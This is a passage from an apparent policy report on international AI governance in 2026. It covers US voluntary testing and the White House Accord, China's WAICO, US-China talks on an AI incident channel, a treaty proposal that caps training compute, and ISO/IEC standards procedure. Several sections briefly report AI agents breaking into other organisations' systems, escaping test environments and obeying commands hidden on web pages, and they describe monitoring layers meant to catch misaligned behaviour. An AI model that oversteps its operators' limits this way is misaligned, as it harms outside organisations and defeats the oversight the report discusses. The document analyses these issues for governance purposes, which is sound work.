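The United States stayed out of the Paris summit statement in 2025 and the Paris Call in November 2026. Ten days after the Paris Call, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," using his preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed very careful management.

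Trump gave a more competitive reason when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI in May 2026. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying that America was ahead of China and everybody else and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that "there's no grouping that's purpose-built to manage the AI economy" (quoted in Brussels Report, 2026). He wants an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. He expects the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" to make countries pay for the same things several times over. In his speech at the Hudson Institute, he accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash", a charge that officials in Tokyo or Brussels could also make about American chips.

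Washington stayed out of the Paris Call even though it creates no world regulator, so these general objections do not fully explain the decision. Washington had endorsed the New Delhi declaration nine months earlier and promoted its own Carolina Principles to the G20. Both texts are compatible with light regulation, but the Paris Call might not be, because it asks companies to comply with official safety standards. The administration seems to object to anything that could lead to binding rules written elsewhere. It is more willing to discuss risk in small groups, and is even exploring with Beijing how the two governments could warn each other of serious incidents.

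### Voluntary rules at home

The main American office for testing AI models is a centre at NIST, which also represents the United States in the institutes' network. In autumn 2026 it changed its name from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term. Its 2025 mandate includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, but the centre cannot order a company to submit a model. In August 2024, under its first name, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release.

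CAISSI still produces useful work. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant action, without instructions to do so, that breaks through its operator's limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent that leaves its test environment on its own initiative meets this definition, but one that obeys a command an outsider hid on a web page does not by that fact alone, because somebody instructed it. The EU asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, and the answers are only useful if both companies count in the same way, which a shared definition would help them do. The agencies also advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security settings. Scale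 AI has also published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The centre's resources are small for a country with America's ambitions. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The government hired a director in April 2026 but dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

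In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is also voluntary for developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* describes the policy as "working collaboratively with the private sector". The order calls for companies to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews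 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
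2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The third layer is the most substantial, since outside auditors may notice what a company would prefer to overlook. However, the signatories did not choose a common auditor or test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Two auditors could therefore judge the same safeguards differently, much as the institutes' scores differed in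 their first joint test. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

Trump got Meta to sign, which the EU could not, probably because the Accord is less demanding than the EU's code and because Meta has more to lose by annoying its own government. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended without signing. It is unclear whether Trump asked them to sign, and Microsoft and Amazon had both accepted the more detailed European code.

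A country whose own rules are voluntary can still lead on standards abroad. Companies and governments in many countries use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary, and the institutes' network based much of its July 2026 guide on NIST's draft guidance. People adopt a good test method because it saves them work, whether or not American companies have to use it. Leading on commitments is harder, because if Washington asked other governments to make independent audits compulsory, they could reasonably ask why American developers may choose their own auditors or drop the audits.

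The state of the centre is probably the greater handicap. Foreign testers can assess a method themselves, but they largely have to trust the centre's findings about a confidential model. They have less reason to do so when the centre has no permanent head, no recent public reports, and an informal line to the White House.

### With or without Washington

Some people who build frontier models believe that a coalition needs American leadership. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* also reports that, at a discussion in Ottawa that week, one policy adviser said nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The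 US government, by contrast, had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The claim holds for any agreement to halt or restrict development, because without the American government a coalition could not easily stop an American developer from working in its own laboratory. It is too strong for other kinds of safety standard. The other members of the institutes' network ran two joint tests while the United States was largely absent, and American developers accepted the EU's code even though their government opposed it.

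Others argue that Washington's unpredictability will push countries to organise without it. An advocate at the Ottawa meeting had recently met people who worked on frontier models in California, and said they did not consider the American government "a reliable, good-faith actor" and wanted middle powers to step in. That account is second-hand and anonymous, and Washington's own conduct is better evidence. Within about a year and a half, it imposed and then reversed a chip restriction, cut off and then restored access to two models, and drafted a letter demanding loyalty from its partners. Canada, which Bean lists among the important countries missing from Pax Silica, signed the Paris Call.

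Yet American unpredictability has also pushed countries towards Washington. The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration the same month the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. Brookings observes that working within an American framework remains the default for middle powers that have not built their own. A government that fears losing its chip supply has equally good reason to develop alternatives and to stay on friendly terms with the supplier in the meantime.

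Several governments have supported both efforts. The EU belongs to Pax Silica and backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for international oversight in September 2026. Singapore backed the same call and signed the San Francisco Declaration two months later. They can continue to support both unless Washington insists on the exclusivity in its draft letter. If it does, they can argue that the efforts do not duplicate each other, since one concerns the oversight of models and the other concerns their supply chains.

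## China's cooperation organisation and its talks with the United States

China has tried to influence international AI rules by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is open to any government, and by negotiating with the United States on AI risks. Chinese officials tell developing countries that WAICO will give them a say in decisions that a few powerful states would otherwise make, but the talks with the United States involve only the two most powerful states in AI.

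### An organisation with 38 founders

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. On the same day, the government published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan covering areas including computing infrastructure, technical standards and safety testing. Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

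Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed.

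Many more governments came to Shanghai than signed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations at the World AI Conference, which opened the next day. The conference is also a large trade fair, so a government that attended without signing had not necessarily refused to sign.

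Another eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Their signatures brought the total to 37. In November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said there were 38 founding members (Yicai, 2026), so one more government must have signed.

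It is uncertain whether WAICO legally exists yet. A state that signs a treaty usually has to approve it at home before the treaty binds it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November, and Guo said that China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government accepted it by decree later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. In mid-November, a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily (2026) still described WAICO as an organisation in preparation.

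WAICO's powers are also unclear. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement of the agreement did not explain how members will vote, who will pay or what happens to a member that ignores a decision. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards, making different products work together and supporting open-source software among the main functions. Harmonised standards could cover safety tests, but could equally cover data formats. Klerk.ru also lists the coordination of national strategies and joint projects in research and education. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a model or stop a developer from releasing one.

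### What members gain and risk

China's most concrete offer is training. At the conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also promised to work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union. In November Guo said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South.

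Chinese open models are a weaker reason to join WAICO, because governments can download them without becoming members. Members might get extra support, such as help adapting a model to a local language or a data centre to run it in. At the same conference Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many chips for large data centres. But China probably has much less hardware to spare than the United States. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says that Chinese chipmakers are probably "many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but China's objections to American export controls suggest that the gap is real.

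China also offers members a say, and this is where its approach differs most from Washington's. The State Department seems to have picked the members of Pax Silica for their chips, minerals or money, whereas WAICO accepts any willing government. Its agreement sets no conditions about political systems or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His presence probably made joining look less like taking China's side. How much say members get depends on the voting rules. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the treaty documents, and it may well pay for most of it.

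A government that joins also takes risks. It becomes a partner of Russia and Iran, both under extensive Western sanctions, and it may annoy the United States, which drafted a letter telling Pax Silica's partners to avoid "duplicative initiatives". Xi used the launch to warn against stretching the idea of national security in AI, which The Business Times interprets as a rebuke to American policy. Members that joined for the training could therefore be drawn into a dispute over chips. Kazakhstan accepted these risks and belongs to both the organisation and Pax Silica.

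### Who tests models in China

China has the model testers that a convener on safety needs, but no single national institute comparable to Britain's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Shanghai AI Lab do work similar to that of foreign institutes, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) works on both testing and policy. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations presented themselves to foreign institutes as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Foreign testers therefore have plenty of people to talk to, but it is harder for them to tell who speaks for the state.

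China also has two frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI. The more official one is the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025. It is guidance for the whole industry and lists loss of human control as one of many risks.

Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI had published the other, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, two months earlier. It is much closer to the safety policies of Western developers. For each dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, it sets a yellow line and a red line. A developer can release a model below the yellow line with ordinary precautions. If the model crosses the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and limit access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should stop. The framework is voluntary. Chinese law does require companies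 to assess and register public chatbots, but those checks have mostly covered the content of the chatbots' answers.

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report on frontier risks. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a group of contributors that included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and the African organisation Smart Africa. They used public information and 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for these risks. Most countries had set up institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

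The recommendations would fit in a paper by the institutes' network. Developers should test for dangerous abilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. Countries should produce test results that others can compare and review, and should check whether developers keep their safety commitments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by what a system can do, without a computing-power threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act. Their report leaves out military uses and does not represent the position of any government or company. It is good evidence that Chinese and foreign specialists can agree on methods, but it offers little evidence about what Chinese companies do.

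If WAICO drew on these organisations, it could offer members test methods as well as courses. If Chinese testers taught regulators in Tanzania or Laos to evaluate models, those regulators would probably keep using the testers' software and standards. That might eventually give China more influence over safety standards than anything in the founding agreement.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main new body to come out of the Beijing summit was a Board of Trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists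 better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two summits, but does not separate May's results from September's.

The clearest commitment came on September 26th. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments said that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. They also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

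The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, show why a channel between the US and Chinese governments would be useful. If Chinese engineers found an American company's agent inside a power station's network, they could not tell from the intrusion alone whether the US government had sent it. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. With a channel, US officials could tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. They would first have to find that out from the company, which might not know what its agent was doing, and Beijing would still have to believe them.

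Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the channel. NIST's definition of a control incident covers agents that break through their operators' limits without being instructed to, but would not cover either of Wu's examples. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other. That is weaker than September's promise to establish a channel, and it suggests that the channel was not yet working.

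In Shenzhen the two leaders talked for about an hour. The American and Chinese accounts overlap on some points and differ on others.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Both confirm it; scope and contacts unsettled |
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September, on "super intelligence" | Agreed in September, on AI | Both confirm it; they use different names |
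| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected this before Shenzhen | Calls for more coordination on safety risks | An American expectation |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says both leaders agreed | Calls for AI to stay under human control | An American claim, with broader Chinese wording |

The military claim comes from a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave two versions of the agreement: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither side will launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not if an officer had ordered the operation. Beijing's account of the meeting, as The Straits Times reports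 it, is compatible with both versions but confirms neither. If China endorsed even the weaker version, it would matter to other governments, since Kerry and colleagues expect no wider consensus on military AI until the United States and China agree.

The governments have kept chips out of the safety talks. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but didn't mention the subject in its account of the summit. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and in the same interview called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Keeping the subjects separate probably makes it easier to continue the talks, but it also rules out any agreement that depends on knowing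 where the other side's chips are.

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve AI talks, but Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would judge the summits by whether they create working arrangements that can settle disputes without the presidents. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

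### Whether two states could decide for everyone

American and Chinese developers build most of the world's frontier models, so their governments could settle some standards between themselves. A channel for reporting incidents would need only the two governments and an agreed definition of an incident. Shared test methods would also be useful without a wider agreement, because developers in both countries would have a reason to use them and testers elsewhere could copy them. An agreement to stop dangerous development would need other countries to join, since a third country could otherwise carry on.

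The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would be the first members of its governing executive council, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join the council later. As many countries as possible would join the agreement.

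The coalition would limit training runs by the total number of computing operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

These limits are very strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. The EU presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, and even then it lets the developer go ahead. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. They would also restrict some research because of these improvements in algorithms.

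To verify the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and watch how their owners use them. Inspectors would need continuous physical access at first. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

That last rule, the limit on chips, is a good barrier to secret training on a prohibited scale but a poor one to smaller runs that should have had approval. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and would need roughly 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. They would pass 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval, in about a week. For these smaller runs, the coalition would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

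The argument for so small a council is partly about speed and partly about leverage. Algorithms improve quickly, so the coalition would need to change its limits often, and two governments can do that faster than a hundred. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The two would therefore have to bring in everyone else, and the plan relies on security guarantees and access to computing power to attract other states, and on sanctions against those that refuse.

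The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for rivals writing rules that others then accept. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return for signing, countries without nuclear weapons obtained promises of help with peaceful nuclear energy and of talks on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A two-country council would probably have to make similar concessions on AI, such as guaranteed access to existing models and chips.

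The nuclear case also shows why legitimacy would be a problem. Most states would have to obey limits that they could not change, and those limits would preserve the technological lead of the two states that set them. China would find this particularly awkward to defend because it has told its partners in WAICO that a few countries should not decide for the rest. Some of those partners might reasonably ask what their membership was for. A government that believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use to make their case, might think losing a vote matters little by comparison, but one that doubts the figure would see two large countries protecting their position.

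Verification would require more trust than either country has shown so far. Chinese inspectors would work in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones, and they might learn much more than the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak and that the United States would give up its lead, but argue that each side could verify compliance itself instead of relying on the other's word.

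American controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China make it harder for the two countries to agree on a register of chips. Any Chinese company that has obtained such chips illegally has good reason to hide them, because an accurate register would expose it to punishment. The United States could promise an amnesty, but it could hardly do so while tightening the same controls. China might also ask for the controls to end as a condition of signing.

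Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they describe stages that would lead up to the agreement. The incident channel could be a modest first stage. To use it, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious failure of an AI system and tell each other when one happened.

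## ISO, IEC and the OECD

American and Chinese engineers were working on shared definitions for AI long before their governments discussed an incident channel. The AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018, with an American in the chair. It belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic technology.

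ISO and the IEC control neither access to a market nor the supply of chips. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, with one vote each. China's member is a government agency, while the US member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private organisation. Companies, universities and ministries take part through their national body.

### Procedure, members and a trade rule

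A standards body gets some of its power from its procedure. Any national member can comment on a draft, and the committee has to answer every comment. A company in Seoul can therefore follow the finished text without feeling that it is obeying a competitor in California. The body also gets power from its members' ability to republish an international standard as their own, so a single text can become a national standard in dozens of countries without a treaty.

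International trade law is a third source of power. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it, if one exists or is nearly complete. If the regulation follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim, such as safety, other governments must presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily unless they can show otherwise.

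A government can still depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security or human safety. The reason might be the country's climate, its geography or a fundamental technological problem. Developing countries also don't have to use standards unsuited to their development, financial or trade needs.

Peru used the rule to win a case against the EU in 2002. The EU had allowed only one species of fish to be sold in tins as "sardines", although an international food standard let other species use the name with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". Today, however, a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019.

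The trade rule is even weaker for frontier AI, because it covers products, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. A government could also argue that a general standard for managing AI is inappropriate for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

The trade rule gives ISO and the IEC an advantage over newer bodies. Their rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), lists six principles, including transparency and openness, that WTO members use to decide whether a standard is international. The institutes' network would probably not meet the openness principle because it has ten members and no formal way to join. Its guide to best practice would have a much better claim to protection under the rule if ISO and the IEC adopted it.

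### One standard from proposal to publication

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its use or development of AI. According to a history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and approved the project plan in October 2020. Members had been working on the standard for two years when ChatGPT appeared. ISO and the IEC published it in December 2023, more than four years after SC 42 set up the advisory group.

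ISO/IEC 42001 went through under older editions of the rules. A single rulebook for both organisations took effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026). A similar standard would now go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Formal period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and experts from at least five of them | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
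| Preparatory | A working group writes the draft | Consensus among its experts | None fixed |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | Two tests, explained below | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same two tests | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | None | Up to 6 weeks |

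A committee of SC 42's size needs at least five members to supply experts. The fixed periods add up to 44 weeks if the committee needs only one round of comments. The total falls to 26 weeks if the proposal vote is short, there is no committee stage, and the draft has no technical changes after the enquiry, which lets it skip the approval vote too. ISO/IEC 42001 took three years, so most of that time must have been spent writing the standard and settling comments.

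To pass the enquiry stage, a draft standard needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (those that have committed to vote and contribute). No more than a quarter of all votes, including those from countries that only observe the committee, may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

Suppose that 40 of SC 42's 49 participating members vote on a draft, 28 for and 12 against, and the other nine abstain. Support is 70%, which passes the first test. Ten other national bodies also vote, nine for and one against. In total, 13 of the 50 votes are negative, or 26%, so the draft fails the second test. If one opponent had given no technical reason, its vote would be excluded, leaving 12 negative votes out of 49, or 24.5%, and the draft would pass. A government that opposes a draft for political reasons therefore needs an engineer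 who can supply a technical objection so that its vote counts.

Before the enquiry, the chair has more discretion. The rules define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition qualifies. Even if it does, they can proceed once they have tried to resolve it, and objectors can appeal but have no veto.

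ISO and the IEC do not pay the experts. Employers usually do, or the experts cover the cost themselves, though the EU has covered some Europeans' expenses through a grant programme called StandICT.eu. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that the committee has more than 800 experts, of whom about 250 attend each main meeting, half of them in person. Recent meetings took place in Seoul, Versailles and Delhi. A large AI company can send several engineers to all of these, but a consumer group may struggle to send anyone.

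A third of SC 42's member countries are developing nations. Kerry and colleagues argue that giving governments, companies and civil society in poorer countries more access to standards bodies would make AI standards more legitimate and better suited to those countries' needs. A country that cannot afford to send an expert to the working group gains little from its vote, because most of the text is fixed by the enquiry stage. Price is another barrier, because ISO and the IEC charge for most of their standards. In 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free.

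### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to deal with them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Outside companies, not ISO, certify organisations by checking that they have such a system and follow it.

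ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what a company must know and do to certify others against ISO/IEC 42001. It came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Anthropic had already announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that January.

A customer can learn from a certificate that the developer has named people who are responsible for risk and that an outsider has looked at its records. However, the standard contains no test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack and sets no level of ability at which development must stop. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could both hold certificates while one released a model that the other would have kept back. Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments in 2026, but that alone does not show that the company had broken the standard, which requires an organisation to manage failures rather than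 prevent all of them.

Certification can also lag behind model releases. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a check each year, and a frontier developer may release several models between checks. SC 42 and ISO's committee on certification are now working on a general framework for assessing AI systems. Certifying individual products might eventually provide more information about a particular model, but it would first require agreement on the tests.

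### Speaking early and with one voice

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, argues that technical skill and economic size are not enough to give a country influence in bodies like these. Influence goes to countries whose domestic institutions tell their companies about international proposals early and combine the companies' views into one position. These countries can then shape a draft before others object.

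On this argument, Europe had the advantage over the United States in ISO and the IEC. European countries typically have one national standards body with close ties to the international ones. The United States has hundreds of competing standards developers, which ANSI only loosely coordinates. Büthe and Mattli found the opposite pattern in accounting, where the United States had a single national standard-setter and its companies fared better. This makes their explanation more convincing, because it suggests that the advantage comes from how a country organizes its standard-setting rather than from Europeans being better at committee work.

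SC 42's records allow a rough test. The first column of figures below counts the 19 leadership posts in the 2025 business plan, including those in joint groups that partner committees fill. The second counts the documents whose editors SC 42 reappointed in October 2020. Editors have less formal authority than chairs but work more directly on the wording.

| Nationality | Leadership posts, September 2025 | Documents edited, October 2020 |
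|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 0 |
| EU members | 6 (Ireland 4, France 1, Italy 1) | 4 (Germany 2, France 2) |
| Britain and Switzerland | 3 (Britain 2, Switzerland 1) | 4 (Britain) |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 |
| Others | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 11 |

Europeans edited eight of the eleven documents, including those on terminology and risk management, and hold nearly half the leadership posts, as Büthe and Mattli would expect. Ireland, which has no frontier developer, has as many posts as the United States. Europe also has more votes. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members for the parent committee's May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, ten of them from EU countries. If all 25 voted and those ten opposed a draft, it could not reach a two-thirds majority. Europeans can also write separate standards, as CEN and CENELEC did on quality management for high-risk AI.

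The American role is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the United States is fragmented yet has held the central posts from the start. According to ISO, Wael Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since its creation in 2017 and will do so until the end of 2027. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* shows that ANSI provides the secretariats of both SC 42 and its parent committee. Perhaps being early matters more than presenting a unified position, or perhaps the influence of American technology companies makes up for poor coordination at home.

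China should hold more leadership posts than it does, because its standards body is part of the government and should find it easy to present a single position. It leads only one of SC 42's five main working groups, the one on computational approaches. One explanation is that established members keep their posts for a long time. Posts are also an incomplete measure of a country's influence, because they don't reflect the projects it proposes or the text its experts write. On this evidence, the theory explains Europe's position fairly well but China's poorly.

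The committee has attracted more members. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards for it. By September 2025, it had 49 participating members, 26 observers and 40 published documents, with 61 more projects under way. Rivalry between its largest members hasn't stopped it from making routine decisions. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 decisions, all passed unanimously unless otherwise noted.

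### The telecommunication union and frontier risk

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards. Its main members are governments, but company delegates also take part. The ITU started with communications networks, but it has run groups on AI in fields such as health and hosts the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports complaints that weak procedures at the ITU let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies left as a result. The paper describes ISO and the IEC as more promising for AI.

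ISO, IEC and the ITU try not to duplicate one another's work. They circulate lists of new projects with voting dates and contacts, such as *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026). The ITU also has the right to see SC 42's documents and propose work to it. In December 2025 the three organisations held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul, and they run a collaboration on checking whether images, sound and video are authentic. They still have no shared voting procedure, so each approves its own standards.

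Little of their work deals directly with frontier risk. SC 42 has projects on reporting AI incidents, risks in generative AI and testing AI systems. It has also worked on human oversight and on keeping automated systems controllable, which are both relevant to loss of control. But its 2025 plan puts most standards for testing machine-learning systems up to three years away, and tests for systems that continue to learn at five years or more. The plan lists a "Potential AGI related topic" once, in the programme of the working group that China leads, also at five years or more. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and several developers expect to build it before then.

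### Whether consensus is too slow

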